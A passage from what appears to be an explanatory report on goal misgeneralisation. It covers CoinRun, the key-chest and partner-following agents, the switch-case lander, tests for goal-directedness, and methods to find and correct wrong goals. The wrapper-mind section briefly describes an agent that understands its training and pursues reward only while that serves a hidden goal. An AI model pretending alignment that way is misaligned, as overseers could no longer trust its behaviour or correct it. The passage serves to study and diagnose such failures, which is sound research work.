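An agent with both mechanisms also has to learn when to use each. Lago (2026), in *Mechanistic Foundations of Goal-Directed Control*, studied this in a small simulated agent based on how infants learn to move. The agent's task is to move a hidden arm so that a cursor reaches a goal on a line. Its reactive route responds to the present situation, while its prospective route predicts where movements will lead. A small network called a gate outputs a number between 0 and 1 that represents confidence in the prospective route.

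Task demand sets how far away the goal is and how precisely the agent must stop. At low demand, the goal is far away but the agent can stop anywhere in a wide zone around it, so a roughly correct prediction is good enough. At high demand, the goal is close but the zone is narrow, so reacting to the cursor's actual position should work better. Lago measured how much the gate's confidence differed between low and high demand, and varied the context window (the number of recent steps the gate can use).

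| Context window, in steps | Difference in the gate's confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 0.004 |
| 4 | 0.010 |
| 8 | 0.045 |
| 16 | 0.113 |
| 32 | 0.192 |
| 64 | about 0.198 |

With a window of 4 steps or fewer, the gate hardly distinguished the tasks, and Lago concludes that it failed to form. Lago argues that the gate needs a longer window because a planned movement takes about 10 steps. Adding layers to the gate had much less effect. With a window of 32 steps, one layer gave a difference of 0.164 and three gave 0.195. The learning rate, which sets how much each training update changes the weights, mattered more. Lago found that the gate never formed if the rate was too low and that the division between routes collapsed if it was too high.

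The numbers rise fairly smoothly, although Lago describes a sharp threshold, and even the best gate shifted its confidence by only about a fifth of the full scale. Part of the failure at short windows may occur because the gate uses the task-demand setting only to weight the remembered steps. With only one remembered step, that step gets all the weight whatever the setting is, so the setting can't affect the gate's output.

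The experiment also can't show which route training favours, because Lago trained the gate to match a supplied target for each level of demand, using actions supplied from outside. It does show that an agent can fail to learn when to plan because its memory is too short, even if the training signal specifies the right choice.

### Does varied training lead to a single goal?

A "wrapper-mind" is an agent with one fixed goal that all its other abilities serve. The blogger nostalgebraist (2022), in *wrapper-minds are the enemy*, argued that human abilities don't work this way, because people can apply the same general skills to many different aims without a fixed goal in charge. Thane Ruthenis replied in *in defense of wrapper minds* that training in sufficiently varied environments should still push agents towards a single goal. The argument has roughly these steps:

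1. In a very varied environment, an agent's memory is too small to hold a ready-made habit for every situation.
2. The agent therefore needs a general ability to work out new habits as it goes.
3. Training strengthens this ability when the new habits earn reward and weakens it when they don't.
4. Any aim that differs from the rewarded objective will cost reward in some situation, so training will gradually remove it.

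Ruthenis expects real training to fall short of this ideal, so the agent would probably pursue something that only resembles the rewarded objective. But the resemblance should get closer as training becomes more varied.

Defenders of shard theory, in which different contexts activate different influences, reject the last two steps. A network could have a rule that makes it more likely to move right whenever it detects a circle. If moving towards circles earns reward, training will strengthen the rule, even though nothing in the network represents reward. The agent could also use a general ability to form new habits when it needs them, without a permanent goal directing that ability.

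One commenter argued that local goals might take up less space. An agent that plays Go in one setting and imitates a writer in another could produce the aim "win this game of Go" when it sees a board, without also needing to store the reward function and work out from it that winning is worthwhile. The commenter conceded that this isn't decisive, since the network might already represent the reward function as part of its model of the world.

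Another objection was that the argument could become circular. If a trained agent turns out not to pursue the rewarded objective, someone can always reply that its training wasn't varied enough. The claim is testable only if its proponents specify in advance how much variety is enough.

The robot example suggests that each position is partly right. Ruthenis is right that variety removes policies that rely on cues which fail during training. If the food and lamp move together during training, the map robot and the replay robot lose reward. If there are walls, the light-seeking robot needs a way round them, and if the lamp is sometimes dark, it needs another way to find the food. A robot that stores "the food" and plans a route could still earn reward in all these conditions, but so could one with separate rules for walls and for dark rooms. If the food was always red, a robot that looked for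 red things would also keep earning it.

Memory limits help Ruthenis's case more. If ten features of a room can each take two values, there are 1,024 kinds of room, and an agent with one rule for each would need a lot of memory. A general planner might need much less, though so might a few rules used in combination. But a general planner doesn't need a permanent goal. In the theorem about world models by Richens and colleagues, for example, the agent receives a new goal each time. So variety in settings seems to support the case for general methods of reaching targets more than the case for one target that applies everywhere.

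Even if an agent has a single fixed goal, it may not be the one that training rewards. An agent that understood its training could want something else and pursue reward as long as that served its own goal. It would earn the same reward as an agent that wanted the rewarded objective, so reward alone couldn't distinguish them. Ruthenis replied that more varied training would leave fewer situations in which such an agent would stop pretending. The critic answered that the situations outside training are practically unlimited.

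In a comment on nostalgebraist's essay, Vladimir Nesov made a different argument for wrapper-minds. He suggested that advanced AI systems may not start out with one fixed goal, but may later become or build systems that have one, because such systems are best at achieving goals. Alex Turner questioned what process would push them in that direction. He added that researchers had never observed a trained agent that optimised a single goal in every context.

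Researchers can't yet tell from the networks examined so far which kind of policy training favours. The maze network's mixed behaviour fits shard theory better than a single goal, but the network was trained on only one game, so it isn't evidence of what happens after very varied training. A better experiment would be to train copies of one network on increasingly varied sets of tasks and check at each stage whether editing one internal state changes the agent's target in all the tasks or only in some.

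### Does search cost too much?

A common argument against stored goals with a search attached is that search uses far more computation than heuristics, which are quick rules that usually work. In a chess position with about 30 legal moves, looking ahead four moves, two by each player, means considering about 30⁴, or 810,000, sequences. A network that has learned to recognise good moves can choose one in a single pass. On this view, if training favours efficient solutions, it should produce heuristics instead of search.

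This is a good reason to doubt that a network would learn to try every possibility, but a weaker reason to doubt that it would learn a search that uses the structure of the problem to rule out most possibilities early. Someone planning a trip from London to Tokyo first notices that she has to cross a sea, then looks for flights, and only then works out how to reach the airport. She doesn't need to list random sequences of streets. The Sokoban network also avoids trying every sequence of moves, by growing paths from both ends.

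The argument also depends on what training penalises. Many networks do the same amount of computation at every step. This limits how much computation a solution can use per step, but a solution that uses less earns no extra reward. The Sokoban agent learned to spend extra steps on planning, presumably because better plans gained more reward than the step penalty took away.

Reasoning models are stronger evidence that the extra computation search needs doesn't prevent it when it improves results enough. These language models write out long chains of working before they answer, which can include trying an approach, checking it and starting again. Developers accept the extra computation because it leads to better answers, especially on problems where a program can check the result.

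But their success doesn't show that the weights contain an explicit goal that someone could replace. A model can benefit from longer reasoning because it catches its own mistakes or breaks a problem into easier steps. The target may also be in the prompt or in a separate program that scores the model's attempts. Developers can change either without finding anything inside the network.

The model may still not follow the new target. In Menon and colleagues' test with the rewritten system prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched goals only when it could reason at length first. This was one model on one task, but the extra computation did make the agent easier to redirect.

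## Why do agents competently pursue the wrong goal?

An agent's behaviour in training usually fits several goals, so training can make it skilled at pursuing one that nobody intended. The agent may store a target that differs from the intended one. It may instead have a feedback loop that controls a cue, meaning a feature that accompanied the intended goal in training. Or it may have learned several good rules and a switch that picks the wrong one. These faults can look the same from outside until someone runs a test that distinguishes them.

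### Three places for the error

Shah and colleagues describe a flight-booking program that stores the wrong target. The program multiplies each flight's cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night by three stored weights, adds the results, and books the flight with the highest total. It learns the weights from two past choices by its user, Alice. Both times, she took the only non-stop flight, which was a night flight. Alice's own weights would be −1 for cost, −5 for each stop and −3 for flying at night, but weights of 1, −5 and 2 also fit her choices, and the program happens to learn those.

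Suppose Alice's next choice is between two non-stop flights, a day flight that costs 3 and a night flight that costs 9. They score −3 and −12 by her weights but 3 and 11 by the program's, so the program books the expensive night flight. It compares the flights well, and changing two of its three weights would fix it.

The robot that turns towards the lamp above its charger has no such numbers. If someone moves the lamp, the robot's feedback loop works as well as before but controls the wrong thing, like a thermostat with a biased sensor.

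A game-playing agent trained by Langosco and colleagues may have had a similar fault. It earned reward only for opening chests, each of which took a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers tested it with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of a run trying to reach keys it already had, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen. A loop that steers towards anything that looks like a key would produce this behaviour. So would a stored target of "keys" in an agent that was poor at recognising which keys were still in the maze.

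To see how the switch between goals can be faulty, imagine a hospital robot that delivers medicine and recharges itself. In training it always recharged at night, so it learned to go to the charger when the corridors were dark. On a dark winter afternoon, it goes to the charger while carrying an urgent delivery. The robot does both tasks well, and its designers wanted it to do both, so its only mistake is when it switches between them.

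| Where the error is | If the misleading cue disappears during a run | What would repair the agent |
|---|---|---|
| A stored target | The agent may carry on, because it still has the target | A different target |
| A loop that controls a cue | The agent has nothing to steer by | Something else to sense |
| A switch between rules | The agent may drop one task and start another | A different condition for choosing |

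One agent can have more than one of these faults. For instance, a switch could choose between two stored targets, and both the switch and one of the targets could be wrong.

### Running past the coin

Langosco and colleagues' 2022 study gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation. One used the game CoinRun, in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles. In training, a coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the coin was placed elsewhere, the agent ran past it. In slides about the study, Langosco and colleagues distinguish this from a capability failure in the same game, which they caused by changing the contrast of the images the agent received.

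An agent that couldn't see the coin would still bump into it sometimes. Langosco and colleagues worked out how often such an agent would miss the coin, and found that their agent missed it less often. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different network, making the coin invisible hardly changed the agent's score. The coin attracted these agents only weakly, if at all.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, agents became much less likely to miss it in the test, and raising that percentage helped further. In Shah and colleagues' version, training with the coin spread over the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere.

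The 2% result makes sense because going for the coin and running to the end earn the same reward in the other 98% of levels, so those levels don't train the agent to prefer either. The levels with a misplaced coin all favour going for the coin. But the result doesn't show where the original error was, since training on those levels could have corrected a stored target, a feedback loop or a switch.

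The basic test also doesn't show what the agent was pursuing. "Move right" and "reach the end wall" fit its behaviour equally well, because the wall is always on the right. To distinguish between them, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went straight through every time, which favours "move right".

The network also had a second output, the critic, which estimated how much reward to expect from each situation. The critic helps train the actor, the part that chooses actions, but does not choose actions itself. Its estimates were highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall, and a visible coin made no clear difference to them. An engineer who inferred the agent's goal from the critic's estimates would have expected the agent to stop at the wall or come back after passing through it.

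These results rule out some versions of each explanation. The network had no memory and received one image at a time, so it couldn't work out a target at the start of a level and carry it forward, as the Sokoban network carries its plan. Any stored target must have been in its weights, and must have been something like "as far right as possible". A feedback loop that kept the agent beside the wall is also ruled out, because it would have stopped the agent there. But a loop could still have kept it heading right and corrected for obstacles, as could a switch between two rules, such as "jump if there is an obstacle ahead, otherwise run right". The experiments provide much more evidence about which way the agent goes than about which of these mechanisms it uses.

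### Following the wrong partner

Another early case is the agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. It followed a misleading partner while its own reward fell. Another team, not Shah and colleagues, had trained it to learn by watching others and didn't intend to produce this failure.

Two features of the agent's training help show where the error was. The developers added a training signal for predicting the partner's relative position, which encouraged the network to track the partner even apart from the reward. They also made the partner disappear partway through some runs, and the agent learned to finish alone in the same order. It must have stored something about the order, because a feedback loop that only kept it close to its partner would have had nothing to follow after the partner left.

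In the test, though, the misleading partner never left. The agent may have stored the wrong order, or it may have just followed the partner. It may also have followed whenever a partner was present and used another rule when alone. Removing the partner halfway through would help to separate these possibilities. If the agent kept visiting spheres in the wrong order, it had probably stored that order. If it stopped or wandered, it had been relying on the partner's position. If it tried different orders and responded to the rewards, it already had a better rule but didn't use it while the partner was present.

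Run-time feedback can correct an agent's course only if a signal that something is wrong leads to a useful correction. The agent's reward fell, but that connection seems to have been missing. In training, the partner always knew the right order, so following it would seldom have led to a penalty. A rule such as "stop following after a penalty" would have earned little extra reward there, so training was unlikely to produce one.

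### A lander that seeks red

Many early discussions of misplaced goals assumed that the agent would search for actions that score well on an internal objective. Matthew Barnett's essay *malign generalization without internal search* argues that an agent can go competently wrong without any such search. He imagines a simulated spacecraft that earns reward for landing on a pad between two flags. In training the pad is always red, and the spacecraft learns three rules:

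- If red ground is to the left, run the left thruster at 45% and the right one at 50%.
- If red ground is to the right, run the left thruster at 50% and the right one at 45%.
- If red ground is directly below, run both at 35%.

If someone paints the pad blue and a nearby crater red, the spacecraft steers smoothly into the crater. It never compares possible actions or scores outcomes.

Barnett calls this a switch-case agent, after the programming instruction that picks which of several blocks of code to run. He describes the spacecraft as "mistaken" about what counts as a landing pad, but warns that the word is misleading, because the spacecraft correctly located the red ground. More knowledge of the world wouldn't correct its behavior.

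The example is also a feedback loop. As the spacecraft drifts left or right, the rules push it back until red ground is below it, so it controls the position of red ground in its view. With rules this simple, we can describe the same mechanism as a switch that picks the wrong rule or as a loop that controls the wrong cue. The difference matters more for the advanced agents that Barnett then describes, which choose among a vast number of routines. Some routines can be as complex as proving a theorem or finding the fastest route to Paris, and can include powerful searches. Such an agent could be highly capable and still fail because it ran the wrong routine.

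Evan Hubinger, lead author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, objected in the comments that this is still optimisation, with an objective that depends on a switch. Barnett replied with the example of a person told to become a doctor if a coin lands heads and a lawyer if it lands tails. It seems more natural to say that this person follows a switch, though one could also say that they maximise the chance of being a doctor in worlds with heads and a lawyer in worlds with tails. If an objective has enough special cases, describing it takes as long as writing out the agent's code.

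Hubinger didn't think a fixed switch between objectives would make an agent much harder to understand, because an engineer could read the conditions and the objective for each one. He was more worried about agents whose objectives change as a result of their own optimisation, as seems to happen in people. He still thought an agent would need search somewhere to become capable enough to be dangerous, though he was unsure.

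They seem to agree about how such an agent would work, and both descriptions imply that an engineer has to examine the switch. She could find every target in the agent, see that each was harmless, and still not know which would be active in a new situation. Barnett argues that a tool built to look for one objective, and for a search that serves it, would miss this kind of failure.

Two of Shah and colleagues' experiments involve behaviour that is right in one situation and wrong in another. In a grid game, the agent gained a point for each apple it collected and lost one when a monster caught it. It could also collect shields, each of which destroyed one monster. The best policy is to collect shields while there are monsters and apples once there are none. One agent trained in runs of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present. When it played for 200 steps, it often destroyed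 all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, so it collected fewer apples. An agent trained in runs of 100 steps did not have this problem.

This looks like a switch that never learned to respond to the absence of monsters. A stored preference for shields would also fit, although the agent never earned reward for picking one up. Neither account holds in its extreme form, because the agent did collect some apples. Its behaviour was between "always prefer shields" and "prefer shields when there are monsters".

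The other experiment used Gopher, an early large language model from DeepMind, and involved no reinforcement learning. The researchers showed it ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Each example had two unknowns, and the computer in the example asked for both values before answering. Gopher also asked the right questions when given an expression with one or three unknowns. But when the researchers asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before answering. It could ask questions and do the sum, but it had learned to always ask a question first.

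### A test for goal-directed behaviour

To call a failure goal misgeneralisation, a researcher has to show that the agent is still pursuing a goal. Langosco and colleagues adapted a test that Orseau, McGill and Legg proposed in 2018. The test estimates whether a trajectory, the record of an agent's moves, is more likely to have come from an "agent", which heads for some goal, or a "device", which follows a fixed table that gives an action for each input.

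The researcher doesn't know which goal or which table to consider, so she averages over all of them. If τ is the trajectory, R a possible goal and d a possible table, she calculates

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × p(R), and p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) × p(d),

where p(R) and p(d) are the weights she gives to each goal and table beforehand. By Langosco and colleagues' definition, a policy shows goal misgeneralisation if it earns low reward in the new setting while p_agent is higher than p_device on average.

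For example, suppose a robot goes along a corridor that runs five squares east and then five squares north. It could be heading for any of 100 squares, all equally likely beforehand. Suppose a goal-seeker makes the right move 90% of the time and each of the other three moves about 3.3% of the time. A robot heading for the end of the corridor would make these ten moves with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. That goal is one of 100, so the average probability of these moves across all the goals is at least 0.35/100, or about 0.0035.

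Now suppose a device can detect only the square directly ahead and departs from its table equally often. Nearly every square ahead of the robot is empty, whether it should go east or north, so even the best table, "east if the way is clear, north if there is a wall", gets four of the ten moves wrong. The probability of the trajectory under this table is 0.9⁶ × 0.033⁴, which is less than one in a million. The goal-seekers therefore explain the trajectory over 5,000 times better than the devices.

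Langosco and colleagues' version used a 20×20 grid and averaged over many possible error rates. They applied it to four kinds of trajectory:

| Behaviour | Surprise under goal-seekers | Surprise under devices | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |
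| Moves at random unless it meets its old path | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |

"Surprise" here is the negative logarithm of the probability, so lower surprise means a better explanation. The test grouped the agent that went to the old place with the two successful agents and separated all three from the capability failure.

But the researchers generated all of these trajectories with a script, not a trained network. The script took the shortest path to a chosen square or moved at random. The test could therefore use only the moves, and any other mechanism that made the same moves would get the same result.

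The test's result depends on which inputs the researcher allows the devices to have. For example, a robot wired to turn towards a lamp has no stored goal, but the test would class it as an agent if the devices could detect only the square ahead. In an open room, the robot takes a short path to the lamp from any starting point, and such devices explain those paths badly. If the researcher also let the devices detect the direction of the lamp, a table with entries such as "if the lamp is to the north, go north" would explain the same paths very well, and the result could reverse.

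The test can also go wrong in the other direction. A robot might store its charger's coordinates but wander because its steering is damaged. Its path would look like the capability failure in the last row, even though the coordinates were intact.

The test is hard to run on large networks. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that sensible weights for the possible goals are difficult to choose and that the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable. Shah and colleagues' definition avoids this calculation and also requires that the agent be able to pursue the intended goal in the new setting. Without that requirement, an agent that only lacked a skill could count as having the wrong goal.

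### Predicting which goal an agent will learn

The early demonstrations showed that agents can learn an unintended goal, but did little to help predict which one. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to predict it from the agent's training history.

They trained agents to find an object in small mazes. There were 12 possible objects, each a cross, diamond, plus or ring in red, blue or black, and they trained one agent on each. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy on a different red or black object. This gave 96 more agents, or 108 in all. They left out blue second objects because the network receives red and blue in equivalent ways.

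To find out what the agents had learned to seek, Brown and Young put them in mazes with two objects. They added a new colour, green, and two new shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond, which made 24 possible objects and 276 pairs. Each agent played 100 mazes with each pair, and they recorded how often it reached each object first and how often it reached neither within 200 steps.

Nothing in training required these choices to be consistent, since each training maze had one goal. To test for consistency, Brown and Young gave every object a score for each agent, as chess ratings do for players. If the scores of objects A and B are V_A and V_B, the probability that the agent chooses A is

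1 / (1 + e^−(V_A − V_B)).

They fitted the scores on three-quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. On average, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.73% of cases. This average excludes nearly tied pairs and comes from a larger set of 298 agents, some of which had trained with a second, worthless object in the maze. The method would fail for an agent with circular preferences, such as one that preferred crosses to rings, rings to diamonds and diamonds to crosses, because no set of scores can describe them.

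Shape usually influenced the agents' preferences more than colour did, and crosses had the strongest influence. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but an agent trained on a red diamond preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds. Black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, had the least influence.

Brown and Young point out that image-processing networks of the kind they used tend to favour shape, but this doesn't always hold. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent trained on a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem, which matched the original line's colour, 89% of the time. Whether an agent favours shape or colour may depend on how distinct the particular shapes and colours are in the images, as the red diamond also suggests.

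Goals from early training often survived later training. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still sought blue objects and diamonds as well as crosses. When the two goals shared a feature, later training strengthened the agent's pursuit of that feature and limited how much it learned to pursue the new one. So an agent trained on a red object and then on a red cross cared much less about crosses than one trained on the red cross alone. Agents trained on more varied features pursued more kinds of object, although most agents still ignored most objects.

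### How latent policy gradients work

Brown and Young explain these effects with a model they call latent policy gradients. It represents each agent's preferences with ten numbers, one for each colour and shape, and simulates how training would change them. An object's value, v, is the sum of the values of its colour and its shape, and the predicted probability that the agent goes to it when it is the only object is

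P = e^v / (1 + e^v).

In each training stage, the model adjusts the numbers step by step to increase

P + τh(P), where h(P) = −P ln P − (1 − P) ln(1 − P).

The first term is the chance of reaching the goal. The second rewards some uncertainty, because real agents aren't perfect. If the maze has no second object, the sum is highest when v = 1/τ. Brown and Young's data gave τ = 0.698, so the value of the training goal rises towards 1.43. At that value, the agent would reach the goal about 81% of the time.

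Colour and shape share this rise unequally, because some features learn faster than others. The fitted learning speeds were roughly 9 for crosses, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for diamonds. The full model also lets training on one feature affect the value of another. If we ignore that, start every value at zero, and let training raise the goal's value to 1.4, we get:

| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
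| Red cross | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Red diamond | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

In the top row, crosses are learned twice as fast as red, so they get twice as much of the 1.4. In the second row, red is learned faster than diamonds and gets the larger share. This matches the real agents' preferences.

The third row shows how an old goal limits learning of a new one. After training on the red diamond, red is worth 0.8, so a red cross already has a value of 0.8 when the second stage begins. Only 0.6 remains to be learned, and crosses get 0.4 of it, less than half of what they would have gained without the earlier training. Diamonds keep their value of 0.6 because the second stage contains no diamonds. Reversing the order of the stages produces an agent with a strong preference for crosses and a weaker one for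 diamonds.

The full model has 57 adjustable numbers, which are the same for all 298 agents. Brown and Young measured its error by how far its predicted probabilities were from the observed ones. The average error was 0.151, compared with 0.368 for guessing that all outcomes were equally likely. A version that used only the last stage of training had an error of 0.204, so earlier training matters. The model also made useful predictions about agents trained in two stages when the researchers had fitted it only to agents trained in one.

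Their evidence for the importance of order is weaker. A version of the model that treated both stages as simultaneous had an error of 0.153, almost as low as the full model's. Order affected particular agents but explained little of the overall variation. The model could also be improved, since scores fitted directly to each agent's choices had an error of 0.092. Brown and Young tested one network design in one kind of maze and trained each agent only once, so the learning speeds probably won't carry over to other agents. The idea that agents learn less about a new goal when they already have an established one may be more general.

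### Do coherent preferences show a stored goal?

An agent's choices can fit a single set of scores even if it has no ranking of objects inside it, because a simple reactive mechanism can make the same choices. For example, a vehicle could have two detectors that pull it towards whatever they detect, one for red with a strength of 0.5 and one for crosses with a strength of 0.9. A red cross would pull with a strength of 1.4, a blue cross with 0.9 and a red ring with 0.5. If the vehicle usually goes where the pull is strongest, with some random variation, a researcher could fit scores to its choices and predict new ones well. But the vehicle never compares two objects or records which one it is heading for. The strengths are part of its wiring, like the connections in Braitenberg's vehicle.

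The ten numbers in Brown and Young's model also don't show whether the agent stored its goal. They help describe the agent's choices, and the researchers didn't look for them in the network's 4.8 million weights or its activations. To find out, a researcher would have to edit the agent's activations, as in the experiments on the cheese-seeking maze network.

Agents behaved much less predictably in a smaller study, *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning* (Dorn, Alex and Krueger, 2023). They generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and the researchers often couldn't explain why an agent chose one over another. The researchers suggest that subtle features of the surroundings determine the choice. A goal-conditioned policy receives its goal as an explicit input, and if they are right, the surroundings act as an unintended input of the same kind. The agents would then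 be switching goals depending on a condition, as Barnett's agents do, but nobody has identified the condition.

The two studies are more compatible than they seem, because Brown and Young averaged over 100 mazes for each pair of objects. If an agent goes to the cross in 70 mazes and the ring in 30, the scores show a moderate preference for crosses. The same average could come from an agent that has a 70% chance of choosing the cross in every maze, or from one that always chooses the cross in some layouts and never in others, perhaps depending on which object is nearer to a corner. A researcher could distinguish these by running the agent many times in each maze. If it chose the cross about 70% of the time in every maze, the layout would have little effect. If it nearly always chose the cross in some mazes and the ring in others, she could change one feature of the layout at a time to find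 which one determines the choice.

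## How could a wrong goal be found and corrected?

A wrong stored target, a feedback loop that controls the wrong thing, and a switch that picks the wrong rule each need a different repair. Some methods work only if the engineer knows which fault the agent has. Others retrain the whole agent and may correct a fault that the engineer never located.

### Replacing the target of a search

John Wentworth's essay *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* proposes the most direct repair. An engineer identifies, among the agent's internal concepts, the one she wants the agent to pursue, then finds the agent's search process and sets that concept as its target. This assumes that the agent contains a general search process whose target someone could change, and that its internal concepts are close enough to human ones to express what its designers want.

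If this works, the goal that training produced no longer matters, but she still has to choose a good target. Wentworth expects that she would have to build it from the agent's concepts and replace the target repeatedly during training, while the search is still forming. He guesses that "user intention" would be easier to express than "human values". He doesn't think the method is robust enough for a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

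One commenter objected that search may account for only a small part of how an agent chooses a plan. No agent can compare every possible plan, so some other process has to propose a few candidates, and that process may favour the old goal. Suppose a robot has learned to propose routes to the north-east corner of a room, and only one proposal in a thousand ends in the south-west. An engineer then changes its target to the south-west corner. If the robot compares ten proposals, the chance that at least one goes there is only about 1%, and otherwise it picks the least bad of the old routes. With 1,000 proposals the chance is 63%, and with 10,000 it is almost certain. The maze network may have had a similar limitation, since edits to its cheese channels worked less well for places far from its usual route.

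Wentworth replied that good ways of guiding a search often work for any target. In a maze, for example, the straight-line distance to the exit helps decide which paths to try first, and it is just as easy to calculate for a new exit. He also expects a capable agent to use the same search repeatedly on smaller problems. The engineer would change only the target of the outermost search, and the smaller targets would follow from it. The commenter agreed that the method could plausibly work on such an agent, but still expected real systems to be more closely fitted to the tasks they trained on.

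Another commenter gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with rules for recognising winning positions. Someone could change its goal to maximising the largest number of pawns it ever has. It could still search, but its rules about winning wouldn't help, and it would need a new table of solved endgames. One reply was that people worry most about general agents, not specialised programs like this. That seems right, but an agent could be moderately good at many goals and far better at the one it was trained on.

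Rewriting a language model agent's instructions is simpler, but any conflicting preference stays in the weights. If no part of an agent specifies its target, there is no stored goal to replace.

### Finding what a loop controls

For an agent that works by feedback, the engineer needs to know which quantity the loop keeps steady. Perceptual control theory has a test for this, which Mansell and Carey (2015), in *A perceptual control revolution?*, describe as disturbing what the organism perceives and observing how it acts in response. The engineer would proceed as follows:

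1. She guesses which quantity the agent controls.
2. She works out how much a disturbance would change that quantity if the agent did nothing.
3. She applies the disturbance and measures the actual change.
4. If the agent's actions cancel most of the change, she keeps the guess. If the quantity changes as much as it would have without the agent, she rejects it.

The first guess about a goal may be wrong even when it looks obvious. In a demonstration from *Just Following Instructions* (Marken, 2017), a participant uses a mouse to keep a coloured disk about a quarter of an inch wide while a computer disturbs its size. The participant does well while the six grey disks around it stay the same size. When the grey disks grow and shrink, the coloured disk grows and shrinks with them, and in the example shown, control is nearly three times less accurate. The participant was trying to follow the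 instruction, but was controlling the disk's size relative to its surroundings.

The same method can show whether an agent tracks an object or its colour. Suppose a camera has learned to turn to keep a red ball in the centre of its view. It may be tracking a ball of any colour, or anything red. Pushing the camera off course won't show which, because it will turn back in both cases. Instead, an engineer can replace the red ball with a white ball in front of a red card, both straight ahead of the camera, and move them separately to see which one the camera follows.

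| What she moves 30° to the left | Camera that tracks the ball | Camera that tracks red | Camera that tracks the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | Turns 30° | Stays still | Turns 15° |
| Card | Stays still | Turns 30° | Turns 15° |
| Ball and card | Turns 30° | Turns 30° | Turns 30° |
| A blue box nearby | Stays still | Stays still | Stays still |

If she moves the ball and the camera stays still, the ball remains 30 degrees off centre, so she can reject the guess that the camera controls the ball's position. She moves the blue box to check whether the camera turns towards anything that moves. The midpoint column is for mixed cases, like the agents in Brown and Young's mazes, whose choices depended on both shape and colour.

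She can test only the quantities she thinks of. A camera that seems to track red might be tracking the most brightly coloured patch, and she would need a bright yellow card to find out. The test can also rule out the right quantity if the agent is too weak to cancel the disturbance. A camera that can turn only 20 degrees could leave the ball off centre even if it was tracking the ball. If the camera tracks balls by day and red things at night, she has to run the test both by day and at night.

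Watching an agent without such a test can mislead an observer about its goal. In *Control blindness* (Willett, Marken and colleagues, 2017), people watched a video of two men holding pens inside the loops of a knotted rubber band. One man had been told to keep the knot over a dot on a whiteboard. The other kept moving his pen, so the first had to move his in the opposite direction, and it traced an odd shape. None of the 102 viewers in the first study guessed the instruction, and some thought he was drawing kangaroos boxing. In an online study, 13% of the 203 people who hadn't seen the demonstration before guessed correctly. Telling people to watch the knot didn't help, since 5 of 40 were right, compared with 4 of 39 told to watch the pen.

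Willett and colleagues then built a computer model whose only goal was to keep the knot in place. Its pen movements correlated at 0.98 with the man's. The model fitted best when it held the knot slightly to one side of the dot, apparently because the man saw the board at an angle and was controlling where the knot appeared to be. But the close fit doesn't rule out that he was simply mirroring the other pen, which would have produced nearly the same movements. A third person could have tested this by tugging at the knot, because the man would have pulled back only if he was controlling it.

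### Why strong correction makes a wrong goal harder to dislodge

Once the engineer knows what the loop controls, she could push the agent towards the right outcome from outside, but the better the loop works, the less this achieves. In the heated room, the sensor reads 5 degrees too high, so the room stays too cold. If someone adds a second heater that would warm the room by 5 degrees on its own, the thermostat turns down the first heater and cancels most of the added warmth.

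| Main heater's rule | Warming from the second heater |
|---|---|
| Fixed heating | 5 degrees |
| Proportional, 0.9 times the error | 0.5 degrees |
| Proportional, 9.9 times the error | 0.05 degrees |
| Proportional and integral | None in the end |

A controller counteracts outside help as it would any other disturbance. If a robot follows a red card when it should follow a ball, for example, it will counteract a push towards the ball. The engineer has to change what the loop senses, either by recalibrating the sensor or by retraining the robot with balls of several colours, for instance. However, strong correction makes the fault easier to find, because a disturbance test gives a clearer result when the agent cancels nearly all of the disturbance.

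### What behaviour can't settle

These tests work because the engineer can separate the ball from the colour, which may never happen in training. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if the same policies are best for both in every training condition. They prove that training in such an environment may produce an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal in a new setting. The proof assumes that training could produce any agent that performs optimally in the training conditions, and that pursuing one of the goals in the new setting leads to very poor results by the standard of the other.

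The proof follows closely from the definitions and doesn't estimate how likely this outcome is. Real training favours some policies over others that fit equally well, which may make the outcome more or less likely. But the result means designers can't rule out the wrong goal by rewarding correct behaviour more carefully in the same conditions.

Friedl and colleagues give the example of a system that learns to say whether computer code is correct. An engineer labels all the training examples correctly. The system could learn to predict whether code is correct or what the engineer would say. These predictions differ only when a bug is too subtle for her to notice, and she can't label those examples correctly. The problem is worse if she makes learnable mistakes during training, because under their assumptions every system that performs optimally will copy her judgement, including her mistakes.

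Knowing the goal isn't always enough to predict an agent's behaviour either. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, consider an agent that maximises a known measure of success and has learned the exact effects of its decisions in training. In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. We can think of the patients as five equally common types, and call the treatments A and B:

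- Two types naturally have good blood pressure. A cures one of them and B cures both.
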